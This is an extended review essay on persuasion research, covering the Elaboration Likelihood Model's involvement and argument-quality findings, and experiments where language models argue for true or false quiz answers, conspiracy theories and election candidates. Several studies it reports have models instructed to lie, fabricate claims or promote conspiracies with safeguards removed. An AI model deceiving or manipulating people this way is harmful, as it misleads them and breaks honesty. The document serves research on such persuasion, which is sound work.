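Johnson and Eagly divided the studies after seeing the results, which makes the contrast look more certain than it is. But moving or removing the one study that was hard to classify hardly changed the contrast. When 182 students rated arguments from all the available messages, the gap between strong and weak arguments was no larger in the Ohio State studies than in the others. The Ohio State researchers may have been better at making students feel involved, but nobody can tell, because 40 percent of the studies had no suitable check on involvement. Johnson and Eagly also suggest that the Ohio State researchers may have been less willing to publish weak results.

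Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis covered 134 effects, many more than Johnson and Eagly had, and according to Simply Psychology it broadly confirmed the model's central prediction. But the doubt remains, because adding more published results would not correct the bias if researchers were more likely to publish results that fit the theory. An average can also support the prediction even when the effect is large in some laboratories and negligible in others.

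In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken followed up the Nijmegen null result by varying involvement, how desirable the promised benefits were, and how well the arguments showed that the benefits would occur. Arguments that promised more desirable benefits were more persuasive, but better evidence that the benefits would occur made no detectable difference. Involvement did not moderate the effect of either.

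This result is harder for the model to explain than the first Dutch study, because one aspect of argument quality did have an effect, and that effect did not detectably depend on involvement. Uninvolved readers may need little effort to see that one benefit is more attractive than another, whereas Hustinx and colleagues think weak evidence is harder to notice. If so, researchers whose weak arguments promise unattractive benefits could find an argument-quality effect even among people who are barely paying attention. As with need for cognition, though, a small study can easily miss an interaction, so the Dutch result doesn't show that involvement made no difference.

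### The replication project

Jos Hornikx and Hans Hoeken are now testing the classic advice, drawn from this research, to use strong arguments with motivated readers and many arguments, of whatever quality, with unmotivated ones. Radboud University's *The quality and quantity of arguments* describes the project, which runs from June 2026 to June 2029 and consists of two exact replications, two approximate ones and a meta-analysis of all the replications.

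According to the project description, the classic study behind the advice "has hardly been replicated". The advice concerns the number of arguments, which suggests that the study is the 1984 experiment. Many studies have varied involvement and argument quality, but they usually changed the materials or added another variable, so they don't contradict the description. If the project fails to reproduce the effect of the number of arguments, that wouldn't show that involvement doesn't influence the effect of argument quality.

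The sample a replication needs depends on how much involvement enlarges the argument-quality effect. If the increase is 0.57, about 390 people would give an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the increase is 0.13, the figure from laboratories outside the Ohio State group, the same chance would require about 7,400. The median sample in the 20 outcome-relevant studies was 80 people, which gives only about a one in four chance of detecting even the larger increase. A replication with 400 people could therefore fairly test the original claim and still tell us little about whether a much smaller increase exists.

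Petty's concern about reusing old materials also applies to the two exact replications, since students in the 2020s may not find the arguments as strong or as weak as students did in 1984. Hoeken also co-wrote the Dutch experiment in which involvement made no difference, so the concern about researchers' expectations applies to both sides of this debate. Publishing the predictions and analysis plan in advance would reduce the concern about expectations.

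### Uninvolved readers in AI studies

Many participants in AI persuasion studies are doing paid work online. They might read a chatbot's case for changing a policy in a place where they don't live, then move on to another task. Nothing they decide will affect them. If strong and weak arguments persuade these people about equally, the ELM can explain the result by their low involvement, whether the persuader is a human or a machine.

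The theory predicts a smaller argument-quality effect in uninvolved people, not necessarily zero. In the 1981 experiment, the estimated effect was about a third as large among uninvolved students (0.34) as among involved ones (1.11). Detecting the larger effect takes about 14 people per group, and detecting the smaller one takes about 140. If the 1981 ratio holds, an AI study of uninvolved readers needs about ten times as many people as a study of involved ones.

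Participants may pay attention even when the stakes are low. People who are paid to read may worry about losing their payment, and in a conversation they have to answer. The students in Many Labs 3 had little to gain from reading carefully, but argument quality still affected their ratings.

Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004) varied whether a message was repeated and whether it was relevant to participants. Repetition widened the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments when relevance was high and narrowed it when relevance was low. If the same applies to arguments people know from the news, uninvolved participants may be especially unlikely to notice the quality of an AI's arguments on a familiar issue such as immigration.

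Asking participants how important an issue is to them mostly captures the wrong kind of involvement for testing whether personal stakes make argument quality matter more. People often call an issue important because it touches their values, and Johnson and Eagly's results suggest that such people resist even strong arguments. If argument quality matters no more to participants who rate the issue very important, that is little evidence about whether higher personal stakes would increase its effect.

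Importance is also hard to separate from opinion. Hall and Householder (2007), in *Objective rejection?*, found that prior agreement was the main predictor of how people rated a message's arguments, and often the only one. Issue importance didn't predict the ratings, but agreement affected them more consistently when importance was high. Researchers who measure importance should therefore also measure opinion, and measure both before people read the message. Johnson and Eagly excluded studies that classified people by answers given after the message, since reading it can change how important the issue seems.

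### Raising the stakes without changing the starting point

Random assignment is better for testing whether involvement matters. Researchers could tell half the participants that a policy may start in their own state next year, and the other half that it may start in a distant state in ten years. Or they could offer a real choice, as the razor study did. For example, an online study could let people choose how to spend a bonus payment after an AI recommends one of the options. But the choice has to matter to the participants. Johnson and Eagly note that some students offered a razor probably used electric ones or didn't shave.

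Researchers then need to check that participants believed what they were told. Petty and colleagues asked the Missouri students how likely the university was to introduce the exam while they were still there. On a scale from 1 to 11, students told that the changes were due next year averaged 5.5, and those told ten years averaged 2.7. The statement worked, but even the involved students thought it far from certain they would have to take the exam.

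Raising the stakes can also change what people think before they read any arguments. Students may dislike an exam more once they learn they might have to take it. Petty and colleagues looked for this in their control group and found no significant difference. But the group had only 18 students. Nine read that the exam was proposed for next year and nine that it was proposed for ten years' time, so the test would have missed a difference of a full standard deviation about half the time.

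Suppose a road toll starts with 50 percent support among people who would never pay it and 40 percent among people who would. A strong message adds 8 points in both groups and a weak one adds 3. Support ends at 58 and 53 percent among people who wouldn't pay, and at 48 and 43 percent among those who would. The argument-quality effect is 5 points in each group, so involvement has not changed it. But someone who compared only the final figures for the strong message, 58 and 48 percent, would think it had worked much less well on the people who would pay.

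A change in the starting point therefore cancels out of the argument-quality effect in simple cases like this one. It doesn't cancel if opinions are already near the bottom of the scale, where weak arguments can't lower them much further, or if people who expect to pay the toll become defensive and look for faults even in good arguments. In the second case, the manipulation has changed which conclusion they want to reach as well as how closely they read.

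The practical solution is to include a no-message group at each level of involvement, large enough to estimate both starting points well. Researchers can also ask participants for their opinion after telling them about the stakes but before showing them the arguments. This takes fewer people, but the question may start them thinking about the issue. Petty and colleagues worried about this in their control group, so they placed the question about the exam among questions on several other campus issues.

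Participants who have to answer a chatbot, and who know that researchers will read the exchange, may care about looking reasonable. The few studies of impression-relevant involvement in Johnson and Eagly's meta-analysis suggest that this could make people more cautious without making argument quality matter more. To test this, researchers could have other participants read the same arguments in a static message, and tell half of each group that nobody will link their answers to them.

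An experiment testing whether involvement works differently for AI also needs human persuaders, with strong and weak arguments at both levels of involvement. If the argument-quality effect reappears at higher stakes for both kinds of persuader, inattention is a good explanation for the original null result. If it reappears only for humans, the AI may be influencing people in some other way. Detecting that difference takes four times as many people as detecting the effect of involvement with one kind of persuader. Even if involvement adds 0.57 to the argument-quality effect for humans and nothing for AI, the experiment would need about 1,500 people.

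## True and false answers from an AI adviser: a difference that depends on prior confidence

Involvement gives people a reason to check an argument, but they also need to know enough to spot its flaws. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments with questions that most people find hard. Participants answered the questions, discussed some of them with an adviser who argued for a right or a wrong answer, and then answered again. The researchers expected advisers to succeed more often when they argued for right answers, a difference called the truth advantage. Participants' first conversations with an AI adviser were about answers they had felt confident in, and the truth advantage in those conversations was 22 percentage points. There was no sign of it when participants had been unsure.

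### Thirty questions and an adviser with a track record

Each of the thirty questions had two possible answers, and they were mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the water. (It goes down.) In a trial run, students answered 47 percent correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

Each participant answered all thirty questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 percent. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to lie. The first four conversations gave the model a track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed adviser in two, and an unhelpful adviser in none. In the fifth conversation, the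 model always argued against the participant's own answer. The researchers counted the attempt as a success if the participant switched to the model's answer.

The experiments differed in several ways:

- In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation.
- In Experiment 2, 128 students got no such feedback.
- In Experiment 3, the researchers assigned 420 students at random to get feedback or not, and either to have conversations or to read a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons. The final question was the one each student had been most confidently right about, so the adviser was always wrong.
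- In Experiment 4, 263 adults took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, who had the same instructions to persuade. Everyone got feedback, and advisers were either helpful or mixed.

The adviser's track record mattered only when people got feedback. In Experiment 1, which gave feedback, the helpful adviser succeeded in 95 percent of final conversations, the mixed one in 80 percent and the unhelpful one in 61 percent. In Experiment 2, which gave none, the figures were 90, 88 and 89 percent, so an adviser that had been wrong four times was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times.

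### Where the truth advantage appears

In the middle conversations, an adviser arguing for the truth had often been right before, so its success could reflect either its record or the answer itself. Jones and colleagues therefore pooled only each participant's first conversation, before the adviser had a record, and the final conversations in Experiments 1, 2 and 4, where the adviser was right or wrong at random. They also kept only conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the participant.

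The last column of the table gives the truth advantage in log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 60 percent means odds of 1.5. An advantage of 0.94 multiplies the odds by about 2.6, and an advantage of 0 leaves them unchanged. These estimates adjust for differences between questions and experiments, so they don't match the percentages exactly.

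| Conversations with a language model | Average confidence beforehand | Number | Success with true answers | Success with false answers | Truth advantage (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, all experiments | 90% | 290 | 82% | 60% | 0.94 |
| Final, all three experiments | 47% | 387 | 81% | 78% | 0.27 |
| Final, Experiment 1 only | 21% | 120 | 76% | 82% | −0.34 |
| Final, Experiment 2 only | 23% | 127 | – | – | −0.38 |
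| Final, Experiment 4 only | about 90% | 140 | 78% | 63% | 0.86 |

The pooled gap of 3 points in final conversations averages very different results. In Experiments 1 and 2, the researchers chose final questions participants had been unsure about, and false answers did slightly better than true ones. In Experiment 4, they chose questions participants had felt confident about, and true answers did better by 15 points.

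The difference in truth advantage between all first conversations and all final ones is about 0.67 in log-odds, with a 95 percent interval from −0.14 to 1.47, so it could be due to chance. In the two experiments with unsure participants combined, the truth advantage is about −0.36, with an interval from −1.06 to 0.35. That interval excludes the 0.94 from first conversations, which is better evidence that confidence makes a difference.

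Jones and colleagues also tested the role of confidence directly. Each extra 10 points raised the truth advantage by 0.19 in log-odds (*p* = 0.003). Their model implies a truth advantage of about 1 percentage point when people are 50 percent confident and 17 points when they are 90 percent confident.

Nearly all of this came from people who had started with the right answer. The predicted chance of persuading them to abandon it was 82 percent if they were 50 percent confident and 60 percent if they were 90 percent confident. For people who had started with a wrong answer, the chance fell only from 83 to 77 percent over the same range. One plausible explanation is that confident people who are right often know something that helps them resist a bad argument, and confident people who are wrong have less such knowledge.

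But the researchers did not assign confidence at random, and people were unsure about some questions much more often than others. One question, about whether both coasts of Ireland are visible from a plane at 30,000 feet, accounted for 52 of the 247 final conversations in Experiments 1 and 2 but did not appear in Experiment 4. Some of the apparent effect of confidence may therefore come from differences between the questions. A better test would be to teach half of the participants some relevant physics first and see whether the truth advantage grows.

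Experiment 1 showed that a model can talk people into false answers, but it was too small to show on its own whether true answers work better. In the final conversation, the helpful adviser persuaded 23 of the 24 people who heard it argue for a false answer, and the mixed adviser persuaded 15 of 21. The mixed adviser's figures imply that it also persuaded 20 of the 23 people who heard it argue for the true answer. That is an advantage of 16 percentage points for true answers, with an interval from about −8 to 39.

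### When the model gives up

The model sometimes abandoned the answer it was supposed to defend. Across all four experiments, it conceded in 8 percent of the conversations where it argued for a false answer and in only one of the 1,467 where it argued for a true one. Almost half of the concessions came from one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The model had to argue that the starter was half its final size on day 5, and it conceded in 54 percent of those conversations.

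The model nearly always failed to persuade people when it conceded, so concessions could create a truth advantage even if people were no better at resisting false arguments than true ones. Only 12 of the 677 conversations in the pooled analysis contained a concession, but removing them reduced the truth advantage from 0.55 to 0.43. Although the *p*-value rose from 0.011 to 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, the truth advantage fell by only about a fifth, and it depended slightly more on prior confidence.

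Researchers should report results both with and without the conversations in which the model conceded, as Jones and colleagues did, because neither version is simply correct. A model may concede because a participant has spotted the flaw in its argument, and removing that conversation removes someone who responded well to a bad argument. But about a fifth of the model's concessions came in its first message, so those are hardly evidence of the participant's skill.

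Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They told several models to argue for or against conspiracy theories. When they told GPT-5.2 to argue for a theory, people's belief in it fell by 14 points, because the model mostly argued against it. Comparing only the assigned conditions would show a very large truth advantage, but would reveal almost nothing about how people respond to arguments for false claims.

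### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, human advisers succeeded in 65 percent of final conversations when arguing for the truth and 33 percent when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded in 78 and 63 percent, respectively. The truth advantage was significant for humans (*p* = 0.001) and just short of significant for GPT-5 (*p* = 0.06), but this contrast alone does not establish that truth matters less when an AI is arguing.

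The experiment doesn't establish that. The estimated difference between the two truth advantages was 0.61 in log-odds, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.5 to 1.7, so the true difference could easily be zero, or large in favor of humans. There were only 56 first conversations with human advisers, and in those the figures were 51 and 43 percent.

Even if the difference is real, it may come from the advisers and not from how people listen to them. Every human adviser first answered the questions, and the researchers then randomly assigned them an answer to defend. When advisers had to argue against their own first answer, they succeeded 74 percent of the time with true answers and 26 percent with false ones, compared with 56 and 43 percent when they argued for it. People seem to find it especially hard to make a good case for something they believe is false. If GPT-5 has less trouble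 with this, its false arguments may be better than a person's.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* reports what looks like a much larger truth advantage. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for a right answer, quiz takers gave that answer 89 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when it argued for a wrong one. For human persuaders, whom the researchers paid for success, the figures were 85 and 35 percent.

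Most of that gap would exist without any persuasion. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70 percent of the answers right, so they would have agreed with a silent persuader about 70 percent of the time when it favored the right answer and 30 percent when it favored the wrong one. Claude raised accuracy 12 percentage points above that baseline when it argued for the truth and lowered it 15 points below when it argued for falsehoods. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by analyzing only conversations that began with a disagreement, so every success meant that someone had changed their answer.

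### Three reasons why a gap can disappear

At least three things can hide a gap between true and false answers, and they have different implications. A truth advantage of 3 points at success rates around 80 percent looks like a ceiling effect, but it could have another cause.

The most familiar explanation is that no adviser can succeed more than 100 percent of the time, so the same advantage in odds adds fewer percentage points when success is already common. The table applies the advantage of 0.94 from first conversations to three starting points.

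| Success with false answers | Expected success with true answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79% | 19 points |
| 78% | 90% | 12 points |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points |

If truth had helped as much in the final conversations as in the first ones, the gap would have been about 12 points. The upper limit of the scale would have shrunk the gap, but not to the 3 points observed. Experiment 2 is less clear on its own. Its adviser succeeded 89 percent of the time overall, so the expected gap was only about 6 points, which an experiment of that size would usually miss. Experiment 1 left more room for a gap. Its adviser succeeded 82 percent of the time with false answers, so it should have succeeded about 92 percent of the time with true ones, but the actual figure was 76 percent.

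Changes in confidence are further evidence, because they also could have been larger. A student who was 21 percent confident in one answer could move at most about 60 points toward the other on the researchers' scale. In Experiment 1, students moved an average of 37 points when the adviser argued for a falsehood and 29 when it argued for the truth. Neither average is close to the limit, and the larger shift was toward falsehoods, the opposite of what we would expect if there were a hidden advantage for truth.

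A different kind of ceiling arises when people know so little that they accept whatever they hear. Someone who has no idea what happens to the water in the pool can't dispute a fluent explanation of either answer. True and false answers then persuade them equally, and a better scale wouldn't reveal a difference. But this doesn't show that they ignored the reasons, since they may have read the explanation carefully and found nothing wrong with it.

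A gap can also disappear because the arguments on both sides seem good to readers. Costello and colleagues asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a fact-checking model judged 91 percent of the theories false. In the first study, average belief began at 55 on a 0–100 scale, so it could move far in either direction. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favor. The two effects differed in size by 1.5 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.0 to 4.0.

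People also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories slightly stronger than the arguments against them, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84. Such ratings partly reflect people's opinions, but they are no evidence that readers saw the false side's arguments as worse. If readers found both cases about equally good, we would expect people who respond to reasons to move equally far in both directions.

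Costello and colleagues did find that belief moved by at least 40 points in 16 percent of people who heard the case against a theory, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. They suggest that truth may have an advantage in large changes of mind. The scale could explain part of this difference, though, because people who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points, while anyone who started above 40 could fall that far.

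### Making room for a difference

When scores bunch at the top of a scale, the best remedy is to collect data that don't. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) illustrates this with simulated exams. When hardly anyone got every question right, the exam could separate the top fifth of examinees into about 369 distinct scores. When a quarter of examinees got everything right, it could separate the top fifth into only about 43. Changing the scoring model made no difference, because no model can separate people who gave identical answers, so the exam needed harder questions.

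Jones and colleagues made students harder to persuade in Experiment 3 by choosing questions that the students had answered correctly and with confidence. The success rate in final conversations fell to 42 percent, from 84 percent in the first two experiments. At that success rate, researchers who varied whether the adviser was right would have plenty of room to see a difference.

Researchers can also use a finer measure. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives under a future policy. In the first study, on science funding, writing with the system raised support by 0.16 standard deviations more than reading a story by an expert. For the second study, on protecting satellites from cyberattacks, they replaced the two attitude questions with seven sliders from 0 to 100, partly to avoid ceiling effects,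 and the effect was 0.54 standard deviations.

The improvement may not be due to the new sliders, because the subject changed as well. When many people have already chosen the top of a scale, researchers can analyze the answers with a Tobit model, which treats the highest score as meaning "at least this much". But they have to assume how far people's true opinions spread above that score, so the model can't replace a question that lets those people give different answers.

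Another option is to compare people who gave similar ratings at the start. Suppose a policy is so popular that half of the participants rate it 95 out of 100 before reading any arguments. Strong arguments can raise those ratings by at most 5 points, so including these participants will shrink the average argument-quality effect even if everyone else responds strongly. Researchers can estimate the effect separately for people who started lower, as long as they choose the cutoff in advance and have enough people in each group. But the groups differ in more than how far their ratings can rise. People who start low on a popular policy may know more about it or have stronger reasons to reject it.

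Analyzing yes-or-no outcomes in log-odds also helps when an effect seems to vary between groups only because of the scale. In the quiz study, Claude's lead over human persuaders was 3.5 percentage points when both argued for the truth and 10.3 points, about three times as large, when both argued for falsehoods. In log-odds, the leads are closer, at about 0.31 and 0.43, because human persuaders had already reached 85 percent with true answers.

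*Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a statistical review, calls a difference between groups "removable" if it disappears on another scale, and notes that no change of scale can remove a reversal. So if true answers really do better than false ones with confident people and worse with unsure people, the two groups differ on any scale. The results of Jones and colleagues tend toward this pattern, but the reversal among unsure people was too small to be certain.

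### A true answer is not a good argument

So far this section has compared true and false answers, but the argument-quality effect is the difference in persuasion between better and worse reasons for the same answer. Truth is a convenient proxy for argument quality because anyone can check it without asking readers what they found convincing, but it is a poor one when the persuader can make a good case for either side.

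How much worse the arguments for false answers were depends on what counts as a good argument. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 made false statements in 94 percent of conversations when they defended false answers and 7 percent when they defended true ones. If a good argument needs true premises, the arguments for false answers were much worse, and unsure people didn't respond to the difference. The two sides may have been equally good when judged only by how convincing they would be if their premises were true, but Jones and colleagues didn't grade the arguments that way, so this remains unknown.

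People can also argue badly for the truth. Human advisers made false statements in 35 percent of the conversations in which they defended a true answer. One question was about which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward. The correct answer is forward, but one adviser explained it by saying that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". A reader who rejected this explanation would have judged the argument correctly but would still count against the truth advantage. Some true answers are also hard to defend. On the question of whether 0.999… equals 1, advisers did better when they argued for the false answer.

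The truth advantage can also change with the persuader's instructions. Costello and colleagues repeated their study with the standard GPT-4o and told it to use only accurate information. Arguing for a conspiracy theory then raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without that instruction, while arguing against one still lowered it by about 11. In about 15 percent of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, which explains some of the drop. But even when it did, the effect was only 64 percent as large as before. The participants were similar in both studies, so the new truth advantage probably reflects a change in what the model could say, not in how well people could judge it.

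A direct test of argument quality would keep the answer fixed and vary the reasons. The adviser could tell everyone that the water level in the pool goes down. Half of the participants would get the correct explanation, that the rock pushes aside more water when the canoe carries it than when it lies on the bottom. The other half would get an equally long explanation that contains a mistake. If both explanations persuaded people equally, the result would be a null effect of argument quality, unlike a finding that true and false answers persuade equally.

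### Hints without reasons

If a correct explanation and a mistaken one are equally persuasive, people may have been swayed by the explanations or merely by hearing an adviser name an answer. Comparing both with a hint that names an answer without giving reasons can help separate these possibilities.

The hints in Experiment 3 were single lines saying that the correct answer was A or B. In the final trials, where the adviser was always wrong, hints changed 17 percent of students' answers and conversations changed 42 percent. The students had been 95 percent confident, on average, in their original, correct answers. Something in the conversations beyond the recommendation itself therefore persuaded many of them to switch to a wrong answer.

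The results with hints also help explain why true answers had an advantage. Among students without feedback, advisers in the first four conversations succeeded 81 percent of the time with true answers and 48 percent with false ones. With hints, the figures were 25 and 32 percent. If true answers had succeeded more often because they sounded more plausible, there should have been an advantage with hints too. But helpful advisers were always right in those trials and unhelpful ones always wrong, so the difference between true and false answers may partly reflect the adviser's record. In students' very first conversations, before the adviser had a record, the success rates were closer, at 65 percent for true answers and 59 percent for false ones.

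Earlier experiments used the same kind of control. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, had 1,192 people judge news headlines and trivia. An AI system then told them that each statement was true or false, with or without an explanation by GPT-3. Misleading explanations shifted beliefs more than misleading labels alone, and more than honest explanations did. But misleading explanations were less convincing when they didn't logically support the conclusion, so people were responding to at least one aspect of argument quality. (One of the examples in the paper seems to have the truth backward. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats an explanation that the box is orange as deceptive, but flight recorders really are orange.)

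*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested how people responded when an imaginary AI system called Theta answered factual questions. Adding an explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta both when it was right and when it was wrong. If the study had not included answers without explanations, it might have found only that correct and incorrect explanations were similarly persuasive, and readers might have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

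Hints are an imperfect control because a conversation adds more than reasons. It also takes longer, lets people ask questions, and lets the adviser flatter them. Jones and colleagues found that advisers who flattered people in their first message were more likely to succeed, although flattery wasn't randomly assigned. A closer comparison would be a conversation of the same length in which the adviser is equally friendly and confident but gives no reasons.

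The experiments also never tested hints on questions that people were unsure about, which is where the truth advantage disappeared. The researchers estimated that about 40 percent of the unsure students in Experiment 1 would have switched answers by chance, and 79 percent switched after a conversation. If a bare hint also persuaded about 79 percent of such students, the model's reasons probably added little. If it persuaded only 50 percent, something else in the conversation caused most of the switching beyond chance, and those students may have been following the model's reasons without being able to tell good ones from bad.

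## Taking the facts out of AI conversations, and what an effect or its absence says about rationality

A one-line hint leaves out the reasons along with everything else in a conversation. Several teams have instead kept the conversation and told the model to leave out evidence, and persuasion fell sharply.

### Conspiracy dialogues without counterevidence

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo talk with people about a conspiracy theory they believed and give them evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months later.

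According to The Star's *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their conspiracy theory beliefs* (2024), the model couldn't talk people out of believing in MK-Ultra, a real CIA program that experimented on unwitting subjects. Rand concluded that the effect was "essentially following facts". But the failure may reflect the model more than the people it talked to. GPT-4 Turbo had little true evidence to offer against MK-Ultra, and a model willing to invent evidence might have done better. The version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them, which suggests that such a model would have.

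*Just the facts* tested which features of these dialogues matter, using eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4 and 1,297 participants. In some versions, the researchers told people that the AI aimed to change their minds, or asked them to debate it. In others, GPT-4 kept its answers short, or offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. Belief fell in all of these. The only version that failed to reduce belief was the one in which GPT-4 tried to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

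So the facts worked even without the persuasion, which had no detectable effect on its own. That null result is not very precise, and persuasion without evidence could still have a small effect. If the eight groups were about equal in size, each had about 160 people, and a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between two groups would extend about 0.22 standard deviations either side of the estimate.

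*Just the facts* also reports that reasoning-based tactics were the only significant mediator of belief change, meaning the only ones through which the dialogues seemed to work, and that people who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's evidence. Both findings are weaker evidence than the comparison between versions, because a tactic can appear to mediate belief change when the model just uses it on people who are easy to persuade, and people often don't know why they changed their minds.

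Facts may also work better in a conversation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. A five-turn conversation with a model reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with a control group in which some people read a static fact sheet about the attack and the rest chatted about something irrelevant. The 0.38 therefore doesn't measure the advantage over the fact sheet alone. Unlike a fact sheet, though, a model can respond to the particular reason a person gives for a belief.

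### Election chatbots without facts

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, took the facts out of some AI conversations about two 2025 elections. In Canada, 1,530 people talked with a model that supported either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, 2,118 people talked with one that supported either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. For about half of the Canadian participants and a quarter of the Polish participants, the researchers told the model not to use facts.

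Participants rated their preference between the two candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows the difference in final preference between people who started with the same preference but talked to opposing models. The intervals for conversations without facts are calculated from the standard errors that Lin and colleagues report.

| Country | Conversation | Gap between opposing models | 95 percent interval |
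|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | With facts | 10.0 points | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Canada | Without facts | 4.2 points | 1.9 to 6.5 |
| Poland | With facts | 9.9 points | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Poland | Without facts | 2.2 points | −0.2 to 4.6 |

Removing the facts reduced the gap by 59 percent in Canada and 78 percent in Poland. Random assignment makes this much better evidence than the researchers had at first. An earlier version of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) covered only American votes. In the paper's peer review file, a referee objected that observing which strategies the AI used was "correlational" and asked for an experiment that assigned strategies at random.

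Besides removing facts, the instructions told the model not to use rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking or "reason-based persuasion strategies", and they dropped an earlier instruction to address people's concerns. One of the resulting messages compared Carney to a seasoned ship's captain and then to a skilled gardener. The experiment therefore compares an argued case with pleasant metaphors, and it can't separate the effect of evidence from the effect of making any argument.

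Some of the metaphors may have put people off. When the pro-Nawrocki model avoided facts, Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points toward his opponent, with an interval from 0.9 to 5.7. A message that merely gave them no reasons should not have moved them. But supporters start near one end of the scale, so a few careless answers the second time would also pull their average toward the middle.

The same Polish experiment produced null results that are easy to read too much into. Telling the model not to personalize its messages reduced the gap by 1.6 points, which was not significant. The interval runs from a 6.0-point reduction to a 2.9-point increase, so personalization could account for more than half of the persuasion or none of it.

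Removing facts also had no significant effect on whether people said they would vote for Trzaskowski. The article's supplement describes the lack of significant results for vote choice as "suggesting that there were no differences in treatment effects across strategies". But the opposing models had produced a gap of 9.5 percentage points in support for Trzaskowski when they used facts, and the interval for the change without facts runs from a reduction of 8.9 points to an increase of 3.3. Removing facts could therefore have nearly eliminated the gap or widened it. Among the same people, removing facts had a clear effect on the 0–100 scale, which is a finer measure than vote choice.

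### Removing evidence and weakening it

Removing all the evidence from a message is a bigger change than making the evidence worse, so the first can have a large effect even when the second produces a null result in the same population.

In Canada, removing the facts reduced the gap by 5.9 points. Suppose that replacing them with weaker facts would have reduced it by a quarter as much, about 1.5 points. An experiment as precise as the Canadian one would detect that difference only about 13 percent of the time, and would need about 17,000 people to reach 80 percent power. The Nijmegen students all read messages that gave reasons, such as better grades, better teaching and higher salaries, so the null result in that study doesn't conflict with the Canadian result.

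The large effect also doesn't show whether people distinguish good evidence from bad. A model that gave no statistics would be less persuasive both to people who believe every statistic they hear and to people who check each one carefully. To find out, researchers have to give people both good and bad evidence.

### More claims, and more false ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that test. The study collected nearly 77,000 responses in the UK and used 19 models. In each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. These included simply being as persuasive as possible, telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, and presenting lots of facts and evidence.

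The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Appealing to moral values and deep canvassing (drawing out people's views before presenting arguments) both did worse than giving the model no strategy.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation was 0.76, but its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the relationship could be almost perfect or very weak. The researchers also randomized the instructions, not the number of claims. A model that tries to present lots of facts may also write longer and more specific messages, or sound more like an expert, and these changes could also affect persuasion.

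Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. In 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*, Rand, who also worked on this study, suggests that a model pushed for more facts starts with accurate ones and eventually runs out.

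The percentages alone can't show that people didn't care whether the claims were true. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 with the other instructions. That is roughly 15 true claims and 10 false ones, compared with at most about 8 true and 2 false. The number of true claims about doubled even though their share fell, so people who responded only to the true ones would still have been more persuaded.

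In one of two tests of the role of false claims, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Persuasion fell by 0.7 points, which was not significant. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. At 20 claims per conversation, that is one extra false claim in every two conversations. Nobody would expect so small a difference to change many minds, so the result is more a failed manipulation than a finding about falsehoods.

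They also tested, across all the conditions in the study, whether inaccurate claims predicted more persuasion after adjusting for the total number of claims. This is like comparing a conversation that has 20 claims, 6 of them false, with one that has 20 claims, 4 of them false. Conversations with more false claims were not significantly more persuasive. This is evidence against the idea that false claims persuade better than true ones, but it doesn't show that the two persuade equally well.

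A third, more informative result is that training some of the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points but their persuasiveness by only 0.26 points, with an interval from about −0.2 to 0.7. If accuracy made a large difference to persuasion, persuasiveness should have risen more, although the training may also have changed the models in other ways.

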